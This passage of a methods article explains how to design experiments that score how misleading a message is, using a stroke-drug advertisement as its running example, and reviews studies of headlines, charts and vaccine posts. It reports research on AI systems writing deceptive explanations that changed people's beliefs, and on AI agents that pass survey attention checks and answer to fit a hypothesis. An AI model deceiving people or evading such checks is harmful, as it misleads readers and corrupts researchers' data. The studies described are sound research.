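The shrinkage may come from people trying to keep their answers consistent. Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether their view had changed since the first question. The effects were 54% smaller than with separate groups among those who answered correctly, and 2% smaller among those who answered wrongly. They warn that this comparison is not fully random, because the message affects who answers correctly. Putting other questions in between to make people forget their first answer did not help,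 and each extra item of survey content went with a very slightly smaller effect.

All these experiments measured opinions about policy. A question of fact gives readers something specific to look for in the message, so asking it beforehand could distort the results more. A researcher can find out by asking only a random half of readers the question beforehand, then comparing the two halves' answers after the message. Before-and-after designs also need a comparison group, because people often change their answers when asked again. These designs can also lose participants, and *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that their promised gain in precision assumes the same number of people take part whichever design the researcher picks.

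A third option is to show each person both versions of a message, but what people learn from one version carries over to the other. Suppose the original stroke advertisement and the corrected version again produce average beliefs of 0.55 and 0.10 in the people who see them first, a difference of 0.45. Everyone then sees the other version. Those who began with the corrected version already know both risks, so the original advertisement raises their average belief only to 0.12. Those who began with the original now learn the risks, and their average belief falls to 0.10. The difference in the second round is therefore 0.02, and the average across the two rounds is 0.235, about half the true effect.

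Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove that, in general, the combined estimate equals the true effect plus half of the gap between the two orders in average carry-over. Here the gap is −0.43. Carry-over does not bias the combined estimate if it is equal in both orders, but that is implausible because people learn something from a correction that they don't learn from the original. It is also unsafe to combine the rounds whenever a statistical test finds no carry-over. When Liu and Zhang took data from a real experiment and subtracted 0.20 scale points from the second answers of people who had seen the versions in one order, the standard test still detected no carry-over. The first round on its own remains a valid experiment with separate groups.

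Showing one person many *different* messages is less of a problem and saves a lot of money. Each reader sees only one version of each message, and the messages appear in random order. Readers may still learn to look for the numbers after three or four advertisements followed by questions about numbers, so the researcher should check whether scores fall as readers work through the set. Wu and colleagues had each participant judge 24 claims, and their analysis allowed for each claim's position and for differences between participants and between claims.

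### Asking what readers believe

The least suggestive question is an open one, such as "What did you learn about this drug?" Readers who never thought about the size of the benefit won't mention it, so the question can't introduce the error that Johar warned about. But someone has to code the answers, and an answer that leaves out the size of the benefit is ambiguous. A reader who writes "it prevents strokes" may believe that the drug saves one person in a thousand or one in three.

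Multiple choice is quick to score, but the options can influence readers' answers. Options from "1 in 1,000" to "5 in 1,000" suggest that the benefit is small, while options from "10%" to "90%" suggest that it is large. Asking readers to make a decision, such as how much extra they would pay for the drug, shows whether the mistake has consequences, but their answers also depend on their income and fear of strokes as well as their beliefs about the benefit.

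Asking for a probability gives *b* directly. Wu and colleagues did this with 304 paid American participants recruited through Prolific. For the factual claims, people moved a slider between 0 (certainly false) and 100 (certainly true), read the AI's answer, and moved the slider again. The researchers then subtracted 50 from each response, so that its sign shows whether the person leaned towards true or false and its distance from zero shows how strongly. A *belief switch* is a change of sign. A *belief shift* is the distance moved towards the AI's position, whether or not the sign changes.

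One reader of the stroke advertisement might move from 20 to 45 on the false proposition, and another from 45 to 70. Both shifts are 25 points and add the same amount to the misleadingness score, but only the second reader has changed sides. The same feature of a text can affect the two measures differently. Wu and colleagues found that a highly confident tone moved people's beliefs but was less effective than a moderately confident one at making them change sides. An experiment that recorded only "true" or "false" would have missed part of the effect.

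They also asked people which side they thought the AI had taken. In 19.3% of responses, people had moved away from the AI's actual position, which looks like resistance. The figure fell to 12.2% when measured against the position people thought the AI had taken, so many had apparently misread the answer. A misleadingness experiment would benefit from asking the same question after the belief question, because it separates readers who rejected a claim from those who never noticed it.

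Two features of this design don't suit every purpose. Participants could not set the slider to 50, because the design was meant to make them take a side. Someone with no idea had to choose 49 or 51, and moving from one to the other counted as a switch even though it meant nothing. Participants also couldn't choose 50 when experts were evenly divided and 50 was the warranted answer. The second feature is that every participant saw an AI answer before responding again, so the study can compare the effects of different tones but can't show how far people would have moved without an answer.

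Wu and colleagues added up to $1.60 to a base payment of $5.60 for accuracy on the factual claims. Such a bonus encourages people to think and to report what they believe, but its formula matters. Suppose a reader thinks a statement has probability *p* of being true and reports *b*. If the researcher deducts the absolute error from the bonus, the expected deduction is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is linear in *b*, so the reader does best by rounding *p* to 0 or 1 (unless *p* is exactly one half). If the researcher deducts the squared error, the expected deduction is *p*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *p*)*b*², which is smallest when *b* = *p*. The researcher can pay on squared error and still calculate the misleadingness score from absolute error.

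A question's wording can shift answers by as much as a mildly misleading message would. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better or worse. People rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question mentioned the party they opposed. A question about the stroke drug should therefore leave out the manufacturer's name and words such as "benefit", and every group should get the same wording. Several questions about the same belief are also better than one. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, effects tended to be larger in studies of conspiracy beliefs that used longer questionnaires.

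Participants may also work out what the researcher hopes to find and try to help, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed but mostly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found little evidence of such effects across five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same. But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combined 252 results from 52 studies, found that telling people the hypothesis moved their responses towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. In a new study, the effect could plausibly range from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it.

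*Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) quotes Gaurav Sood, who explains the small demand effects by saying that people aren't paying attention. In most of Mummolo and Peterson's tests on one platform, hints about the hypothesis raised the share of participants who could identify it by no more than 10 percentage points. If Sood is right, small demand effects are little reassurance, because people who skip the instructions will also skip the small print in an advertisement.

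In misleadingness experiments, the bigger danger is that participants who guess the purpose will read with unusual care and make fewer mistakes. Filler questions about the picture, the price and the dosage help keep the question about the size of the benefit from standing out. Some fillers should concern true claims that the message supports, so that a participant can't do well by disbelieving everything. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of methods in experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough, and that researchers who still have doubts can estimate how large the distortion could be.

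The measures described so far test beliefs within minutes of reading. A retest after a week or a month shows whether the false belief lasts, which matters if people will act on it later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues), a survey of studies published up to October 2025, describes experiments in three countries in which conversations with an AI changed voters' preferences, and part of the change lasted more than a month. A delayed score also depends on what readers remember. They may remember "halves" long after forgetting the two risks printed beside it, in which case the corrected version would look worse on the retest.

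### Reading conditions

Careful and hurried readers can be misled to very different degrees, so no setting for measuring misleadingness is neutral. Suppose the stroke advertisement scores 0.45 among people who glance at it and 0.10 among people who study it. Its correct score is then 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.38 for an audience where 80% only glance, and about 0.21 for a paid panel where 30% do.

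A time limit can imitate how people read a social media feed, and a minimum reading time can imitate how a patient reads a leaflet. When neither is clearly right, it is better to let people read at their own pace, record how long they take, and report how the score varies with reading time. That pattern only suggests an effect of reading speed, because people who read fast differ in other ways too. Measuring the effect of haste requires assigning the time limits at random.

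Whether participants may look things up also affects what the score measures. If they may search the web, as they could in everyday life, the score reflects any corrections they find. Without searching, it measures the impression the message leaves by itself. In an online study, researchers can ask participants not to search but can't stop them, and a bonus for accuracy makes searching more tempting. Questions about a fictitious product avoid this problem because the web has no information about it.

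The material surrounding a message is also part of the stimulus. Removing the company's name from an advertisement, or the comments from a social media post, changes what readers are judging. *Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) used more than 170,000 observations from Germany, Italy and the UK to study how corrections by other users affect whether people think a news item is accurate. Researchers should leave this material in if they want to know what happens on a platform, or remove it if they want a score for the wording alone.

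Attention checks are instructions such as "choose 'strongly disagree' here", which catch people who aren't reading. Dropping everyone who fails makes the data cleaner but changes which readers the sample represents. Jordan and colleagues dropped people who failed two or more of six checks, which removed about 1% of participants from Prolific and about 12% from Lucid, another supplier. If inattentive people are the ones who miss qualifications in real life, removing 12% of a sample could lower the score noticeably. A single failure is also weak evidence of inattention. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who points out that people who are trying hard still have lapses, and that low pay and a long, dull task make people rush.

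The checks should come before the message. If they come after it, one version may bore or confuse more people into failing them than the other, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. For the same reason, a researcher must not drop people for wrong answers to the belief questions. Wu and colleagues excluded ten participants who got less than half of the factual claims right. That is defensible in a study where the AI's answers were always correct, but in an experiment on misleading messages it would exclude the people who had been most misled.

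### Recruiting readers

Researchers can recruit hundreds of readers in an afternoon through paid online panels, but many of those readers take surveys very often. In Jordan and colleagues' study, the typical Prolific participant had taken at least 30 surveys in the past month. The typical member of AmeriSpeak, a panel that invites randomly chosen households and doesn't accept volunteers, had taken two. Such practised participants as those on Prolific may be quicker to spot a trick question. Jordan and colleagues found no sign that practice changed the effect of asking questions twice, but they didn't test whether practised participants are harder to mislead.

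Participants can also differ from the intended audience in education and trust in AI. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 84.7% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and 94.1% had at least moderate trust in AI. Their scores may be a poor guide to how older patients would read an advertisement for a stroke drug. The best remedy is to recruit participants from the intended audience. If that costs too much, the researcher can recruit a smaller group from that audience and check whether its scores match the panel's.

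The experiment should measure readers' prior knowledge separately, because it affects both what they believe at the start and how far a message can change that belief. Asking them how common strokes are before they read would reveal what the experiment is testing. A few general questions about risk and percentages, mixed with unrelated ones, would reveal less and still let researchers score readers who are comfortable with numbers separately from those who are not.

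### Answers written by AI

Some of the "readers" in an online experiment may also be software. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys by itself. It gives a language model an invented age, income and education, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It could also infer what the researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly. Attention checks were a good defence against careless people, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes, but language models follow complex instructions well.

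Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying on a panel, where the company tracks each member's devices and history. They also distinguish between people who use AI to help with an answer, people who hand a whole survey to an AI agent, and agents that operate on a panel with no human involved. Westwood tested only the survey-taking. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. It does not establish how often AI answers turn up in practice.

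Estimates of AI use in online survey responses vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a spring 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outsiders can't inspect. The participants had good records on their platforms.

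Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published higher figures in October, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that detected agents and that almost no human failed. The share of responses failing at least one of these five was 6.0% on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been humans who looked up or pasted answers, rather than AI agents. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 per platform. Still, the ranking agrees with the earlier study, and both give good reason to avoid MTurk.

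AI-generated responses can lower or raise a misleadingness score, depending on how the systems answer. Suppose a share *c* of the responses in every group comes from AI systems that answer correctly. Their error is zero, so the measured score falls from its true value *M* to (1 − *c*)*M*. A true score of 0.35 becomes 0.33 when *c* is 6% and 0.21 when it is 41%. If the systems instead infer the hypothesis and answer to fit it, giving 1 after the advertisement and 0 without it, the score rises to (1 − *c*)*M* + *c*. The same true score then becomes 0.39 when *c* is 6% and 0.62 when it is 41%.

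If some of the human data comes from language models, an AI judge will agree with it partly because the judge resembles those models, and the comparison will overstate how well the judge matches human readers.

Partial use of AI is probably more common than full automation. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of Prolific participants reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though not everyone who does so is consulting a chatbot. A participant who pastes the stroke advertisement into a chatbot and asks what it means is no longer reading it as the public would. This is a reason to use sliders and numbers for the main measurement and to keep open questions short.

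The most effective test that Zhang and colleagues tried measured typing. It flagged respondents whose keystrokes were too fast, too even or too few, and nobody tested in person failed it. Another test hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads but humans don't see. Outside experts who didn't know about the tests built AI agents, and the tests caught every one. An agent whose designer knew the tests passed them all, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Researchers should therefore change their tests often and not announce them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the tests may miss people who answer surveys themselves with some help from AI.

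Recruitment matters as much as detecting AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that was advertised openly in September 2025 and expected to draw about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that the risk is much lower when researchers choose whom to invite, and close to nil in face-to-face interviews. If others will use the scores to fit AI judges, it would be worth testing some of the messages in person as a check on the rest.

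However, Rilla and colleagues note that drawing attention to AI may make participants suspicious. Suspicious participants read more carefully in this kind of experiment, so a stern notice about AI at the start could lower the score it is meant to protect.

### Preregistration, debriefing and ethics

These choices give a researcher many chances to steer the result, even unintentionally. Preregistration, which means publicly filing the plan before collecting data, limits those chances. The plan should list the messages and how the researcher chose them, the exact questions, the rules for excluding people, and the comparison that produces the score. The exclusion rules matter most, because a researcher who has seen the data can nearly always find a reason to drop readers whose answers are inconvenient. The researcher can still change the plan for a good reason, as long as they report the change.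 Jordan and colleagues reported that they had replaced one planned analysis with a simpler one, and explained why.

A successful experiment will leave some participants believing something false. Wu and colleagues avoided this in their fact-checking task by showing only correct answers, but researchers studying misleading messages cannot. The harm is small if the false belief is about a banana's calories and more serious if it is about medicine. An advertisement already in circulation adds little to what people would see anyway. If the researcher writes a new one, the researcher is responsible for any false belief it creates, so the advertisement should be for a product that nobody can buy.

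A consent form that fully explains the study can also bias it, because telling participants that "some of these advertisements are misleading" would change how they read them. Researchers usually say on the form that they will explain the full purpose at the end, and let participants withdraw their answers after hearing it.

The explanation at the end, or *debriefing*, should give the facts, since telling people only that an advertisement was misleading doesn't tell them what to believe instead. For the stroke drug, it should give both risks and state that one person in 1,000 benefits. Everyone should get it, including the comparison group, who may have arrived with the same misconception. The researcher can then ask the belief question again. If the average belief is still higher among people who saw the advertisement than among the others, the debriefing has failed and needs rewriting.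 A delayed retest requires the researcher to postpone the debriefing, which leaves people misinformed until the retest is over.

### A protocol for the stroke advertisement

The following plan combines these choices for an editor who wants to know how much the advertisement misleads adults who might be offered the drug.

1. **Messages.** Prepare the original ("halves the risk of stroke") and a corrected version that adds "from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000", identical in every other way. Choose an unrelated advertisement of similar length for the comparison group, and two ordinary advertisements for everyone to read as well.
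2. **Plan.** Register the proposition "at least 1 in 100 people who take this drug avoid a stroke because of it", with a warranted belief of 0. Register the exclusion rules and the number of readers too, which depends on how much their answers vary.
3. **Readers.** Recruit adults over 50 by invitation from a panel that checks identities. Before they see any advertisement, give them two attention checks, a few questions about percentages, and one unrelated question that they must type an answer to. Exclude people only on the basis of this part.
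4. **Assignment.** Assign each reader at random to the original, the corrected version or the unrelated advertisement. Ask nothing about strokes beforehand. Let people read at their own pace, and record the time.
5. **Questions.** Remove the advertisements and tell every group that the drug is a tablet for preventing strokes. Ask how likely the proposition is to be true, on a slider from 0 to 100 that can stop at 50, and then how many of 1,000 people who take the drug avoid a stroke because of it. Mix in questions about the ordinary advertisements. Pay a small bonus based on squared error, and ask people not to look anything up.
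6. **Interpretation.** Ask the two groups that saw an advertisement for the drug what it claimed. Keep this question until last, so that it can't influence the answers about belief.
7. **Debriefing.** Show everyone both risks, explain the purpose, repeat the slider question and offer to delete their answers. Leave out the delayed retest, because the subject is medical.
8. **Scores.** Report the average error after the original minus the average error in each of the other two groups, as separate figures. Add the share of readers above 0.5 in each group, and the scores for faster and slower readers.

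## What experiments on misleading headlines, charts and explanations have measured

Researchers have run experiments that resemble this plan on headlines, charts, vaccine news and AI-written explanations. Most tested whether a technique, such as starting a bar chart's axis above zero, misleads people. Fitting an AI judge requires more, because the judge has to score one message at a time. An experiment's usefulness for this therefore depends on what readers had to answer, what the researchers compared the message with, and how many people read each version.

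### Headlines above accurate articles

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that were true but emphasised a minor point. They wrote articles about burglaries and deaths in natural disasters, each reporting a slight recent rise within a larger long-term fall. For the burglary article, half of the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", which gave the main point, and half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that 51 students took part. They averaged 58% on a quiz about the articles after a headline that gave the main point and 46% after a misleading one.

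The matching headline serves as a corrected version, but quiz marks don't measure belief. A student who forgets the long-term trend hasn't necessarily concluded that burglary is getting worse. According to an account of the study quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual articles still drew sound inferences because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to notice and allow for. With opinion articles, the misleading headlines distorted readers' inferences but didn't impair their memory. That result is closer to misleadingness as defined here than the 12-point drop in quiz marks is.

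These students also had the whole article to read. Ecker and colleagues say there is little doubt that people who read only a misleading headline form misconceptions, but their experiment measured the combined effect of headline and article. If most of a headline's audience will never click on it, the researcher should show participants the headline without the article.

In a second experiment, 47 students read crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim or the prosecutor. When the headline was about the culprit, students rated the pictured victims and prosecutors less favourably. Nothing false is said about the victim, and there is no warranted belief about how pleasant a stranger's face looks, so the misleadingness score can't measure this effect.

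Later work has turned to clickbait. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* covers headlines that overstate a finding ("White wine has a scary link to skin cancer") and headlines phrased as a question that the article then answers. It warns that articles often fail to correct such headlines fully, and cites Ecker and colleagues as evidence that some of the misinformation persists even after a full correction.

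Rony (2025), in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, compared misleading headlines with corrected ones. He asked journalists and readers how they would correct a headline, and they suggested adding a note of uncertainty, restoring missing context, or removing emotional language. He then randomly assigned 399 people to one of six headline versions and measured, among other things, how accurately they interpreted the news. Corrections improved accuracy, especially removing emotional language, and did not make the headlines less engaging. These results can help an editor choose how to rewrite a headline. They are averages for each kind of correction, with about 66 readers per version.

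### Charts of the same data

Charts suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can replot the same numbers without the distortion, which makes an almost ideal corrected version. In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey and colleagues (2015) built four misleading charts and tested them on people recruited online. A CMS.633 course commentary with the same title lists the techniques as a truncated axis (one that starts above zero), quantities drawn as areas, a stretched or squashed line chart, and an inverted axis. Inverting the axis reverses the message, making a rise look like a fall, while other distortions exaggerate or understate it. According to the commentary, changing the line chart's proportions distorted answers the most.

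However, the experiment used only one chart for each technique, so it can't separate the two. Stretching the line chart twice as far would presumably have misled people more, and cutting less off the truncated axis would have misled them less. The ranking is therefore reliable for those four charts but not for the techniques in general, no matter how many people took part.

Lauer and O'Brien (2020), in *How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs*, tested whether distorted charts and exaggerated titles deceive people. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), who later showed the study's charts to AI models, describe them in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*. There were four pairs, each presenting the same data with and without a distortion. Two of the distorted charts had truncated axes, one had misleading bubbles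 and one was a three-dimensional pie chart. People answered on a scale from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"), and they tended to give different answers to the two charts in a pair.

Because both groups saw the same data, a difference between their answers shows that the drawing affected them. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, because nobody has defined how much "a lot" is. Researchers usually treat the undistorted chart as the standard, which is reasonable for sales figures. But a global temperature chart whose axis starts at absolute zero would show a flat line, and readers would conclude that little had changed. To turn such ratings into a misleadingness score, researchers would need to define the warranted answer or ask readers for a number instead.

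Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, asked questions that had correct answers. They drew four pairs of charts for each of 14 types of distortion, 112 charts in all, and showed every chart to every participant. They told participants to work quickly, as if scrolling through social media. Of 78 students, 68 passed enough simple checks to be included.

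When students had to type a number, the researchers calculated the answers that a careful reader and a reader fooled by the chart would give, and set the cut-off at the geometric mean of the two. If the correct answer were 20 and the fooled one 80, the cut-off would be √(20 × 80) = 40, and any answer below it would count as right. This allows for imprecise reading, but it also counts an answer of 39 as fully correct.

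Rho and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so 80% correct means odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 4 means that distorting the chart reduces these odds to 1 to 1, or 50% correct. The last column of the table converts some of their results this way, assuming 80% of readers answer correctly when the chart is not distorted.

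| Distortion | Odds ratio | Correct with the distortion, if 80% without |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart, uneven time intervals | 15.4 | 21% |
| Line chart, inverted vertical axis | 7.1 | 36% |
| Line chart, two different vertical axes | 6.3 | 39% |
| Pie chart, three-dimensional | 4.2 | 49% |
| Scatter plot, reversed horizontal axis | 4.1 | 49% |
| Bar chart, three-dimensional | 1.8 | 69% |
| Line chart, truncated axis | 1.5 | 73% |
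| Bar chart, truncated axis | 1.4 | 74% |
| Map, inverted colour scale | 1.1 | 78% |

Three other distortions had no significant effect: line charts with axes that ran far too high, bar charts with the same flaw, and bar charts that used pictures for bars. The figure for the map is also too small to distinguish from chance with 272 answers for each version. The same distortion can have very different effects in different types of chart. Reversing a scale was very misleading in a line chart, less so in a scatter plot and hardly at all in a map.

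The small effect of truncated axes is surprising, because they are the standard example of a misleading chart and Lauer and O'Brien used them in two of their four pairs. The question readers were asked probably explains much of the difference. A reader asked for a value can work it out from the numbers on the axis, but one asked whether a difference is small or large is more likely to go by the height of the bars. Both kinds of answer reflect real effects of the chart, and an AI judge fitted to one could be badly wrong about the other.

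Every student in this experiment saw 56 misleading charts in one half of the session and undistorted charts of the same data in the other. Some probably learned to check the axes, which would make the measured effects smaller than those on someone who sees a single misleading chart in a newspaper.

Tonglet and colleagues also report results for two collections of test charts. In CALVI, people answered 80% of questions about ordinary charts correctly and 39% of questions about misleading ones. The 45 misleading charts and 15 ordinary ones aren't matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. CHARTOM, which several of Rho's group helped to build, asks the same question about both versions of each chart, and accuracy fell from 89% on the ordinary versions to 49% on the misleading ones. Accuracy varied widely with the type of chart. People were right 92% of the time about charts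 that misused area but only 16% of the time about charts with two vertical axes.

### Vaccine headlines, tested and untested

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) measured the effects of 130 headlines and then predicted the effects of thousands more. Of the experiments described here, it comes closest to the full method of calibrating an AI judge against human readers.

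VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing it, they said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average compared with the neutral post. The effect did not vary significantly with age, gender, party or earlier intentions, but it varied substantially between items, and being false was not enough for an item to lower intentions.

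The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that had been popular on Facebook. A separate group rated each headline on how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which party it favoured, and how harmful or helpful to health it made the vaccine seem. The researchers then looked for ratings that predicted the measured effects. They used a meta-regression, in which each data point is one headline's estimated effect. In simplified form:

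effect of a headline = *a* + *b* × (how harmful it makes the vaccine seem) + *u* + *e*

Here *a* and *b* are the same for all headlines, *u* is a real difference between headlines that the rating doesn't capture, and *e* is the error from testing each headline on a limited number of people. Perceived harm was the only rating that consistently predicted the effect. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but falsity had no significant effect after controlling for perceived harm. A judge that scored only factual accuracy would therefore have missed most of what predicted a headline's effect.

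In the final step, the researchers combined the survey results with language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine that people had shared on Facebook in early 2021. Almost none of these links had been tested in an experiment. The harm rating corresponds to the AI judge's score, and *a* and *b* convert it to an effect on readers, as subtracting 40 and halving did in the earlier example with three advertisements. To apply the method to drug advertising, a researcher would measure misleadingness scores for perhaps a hundred advertisements, fit the judge to them, and use it on the rest.

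Multiplying each predicted effect by the number of views gives an estimate of total impact. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that flagged and unflagged content together lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points per user. Nearly all of this came from unflagged stories, often in mainstream outlets, that suggested the vaccine might be harmful. The unflagged content was less persuasive but much more widely seen (MIT Sloan, 2024). Another MIT Sloan article gives the ratio of the two total effects as 46, under the heading "46 times more potent". Anyone who read only that heading would probably think that individual unflagged headlines were more persuasive than flagged ones, when they were less so.

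Predicting a total is easier than predicting the effect of one headline. The equation gives two headlines with the same harm rating the same prediction, even if one has a much larger *u*. Many of these errors cancel out over 13,206 links, but they don't in a prediction for a single headline. The total also depends on assumptions that a single-exposure experiment can't test. The average user saw about 12 vaccine links, and the twelfth may not have the same effect as the first.

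An effect on intentions also differs from an effect on false beliefs. Suppose a headline truthfully reports that a healthy man died two weeks after his vaccination. One reader concludes that the vaccine killed him and decides against it. Another draws the same false conclusion but already planned to refuse the vaccine. A third learns from a different, fair article that the vaccine has a rare side effect, and decides to wait. The first two readers have been misled, but the measured intention to get vaccinated falls only for the first and third. The question "will you get vaccinated?" also has no warranted answer, unlike "how many people has the vaccine killed?", so *M* can't be calculated from intentions alone.

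Intentions help estimate harm, which the misleadingness score leaves out, but they don't measure behaviour directly. A 2.3-point fall in intentions among 233 million users would be about 5.4 million people. The researchers estimated about 3 million more vaccinations, which implies that little more than half of the change in intentions would have become a change in behaviour.

Other researchers have found small effects or none. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single piece of true or false information about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to be vaccinated. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes from several experiments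 that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. These results are compatible with a fall of 1.5 points, which most experiments are too small to detect.

### Explanations written by AI

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured belief directly by asking 589 Americans to each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), giving 11,780 observations. (The paper's totals of about 24,000 also include other participants' ratings of trivia statements.) After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. The system was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

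The explanations came from GPT-3, a language model several generations old. The researchers had it complete the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for 40 headlines, five times each. They ranked the results by relevance and repetition, checked the facts and the logic, and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Selecting good explanations makes sense for testing what deception can do, but the results don't show how misleading the model's typical output was.

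Deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72, compared with honest verdicts. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. A rating of *r* is a belief of (*r* − 1)/4, so dividing the totals by 4 gives misleadingness scores of about 0.26 for false headlines and 0.61 for true ones. These scores are relative to honest feedback, which works like a corrected version, so scores relative to no feedback would be lower.

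Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Counting movement in either direction, deceptive explanations shifted people's ratings by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and ratings often had less room to move towards the truth. Someone who has already rated a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. If people started out mostly right, a deceptive explanation could therefore move them further without being better written or more convincing. The effect of adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict is better evidence that the wording itself matters.

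The quality of the argument also mattered, at least for false headlines. People believed these 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it would not support the verdict even if it were true. An AI judge that gave every deceptive explanation the same score would miss this difference, which is about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation.

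### How many people read each message

Most of these researchers published averages for a technique or a type of message. Their data could also supply a score for each message if enough people read that message. The table gives the approximate number of readers per message, assuming that readers were spread evenly.

| Experiment | Comparison | Messages | Readers per version | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
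| Ecker and colleagues, factual articles | Matching headline | 2 articles | 25 | Average for misleading headlines |
| Rony | Corrected headline | 6 headline versions | 66 | Average for each kind of correction |
| Rho and colleagues | Undistorted chart | 56 pairs | 68 | Average for each distortion |
| Allen, Watts and Rand, first experiment | Neutral post | 40 items | Up to 215 | Effects of items, and their average |
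| Allen, Watts and Rand, second experiment | Neutral post | 90 headlines | Up to 112 | Effects of headlines, used to fit a prediction |
| Danry and colleagues | Honest feedback | 28 headlines | 105 | Average for true and for false headlines |

Wu and colleagues collected at most about ten responses to each version of their AI-written answers. That was enough to estimate the effect of a confident tone across all the claims, but it provides very little evidence about any single answer.

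Whether a hundred readers are enough depends on the size of the effect. Suppose ratings in the experiment by Danry and colleagues have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With 105 readers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups for one headline is 1.3 × √(2/105), or about 0.18 points. Deceptive explanations moved belief in false headlines by 1.03 points compared with honest ones, so a typical effect would be easy to detect.

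The effect of a single vaccine headline is much harder to measure. If individual changes in intention have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average change among 112 readers has a standard error of about 1.4 points (15/√112). That is nearly as large as the average effect of misinformation in the first experiment. The researchers could still fit a line through 90 of these estimates, because the errors partly cancel out, but they couldn't reliably rank the headlines. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 900 readers for each headline, or 81,000 for all 90 if each person saw only one.

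The experiments also provide little information about how much the effect varies between messages that use the same technique. Pandey and colleagues tested one chart per technique. Rho and colleagues tested four, and their statistical model allowed some pairs of charts to be harder to read than others, but they reported only one misleading effect for each type of distortion. The 40 vaccine items are better evidence, because all were debunked misinformation on one subject and their effects still varied substantially. Knowing the average effect of leaving out the baseline risk would therefore not be enough to score the stroke advertisement's claim, "halves the risk of stroke". The researcher would also need to test several advertisements that leave it out, each on enough readers to tell real differences from chance.

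## What an average of readers conceals, and how noisy it is

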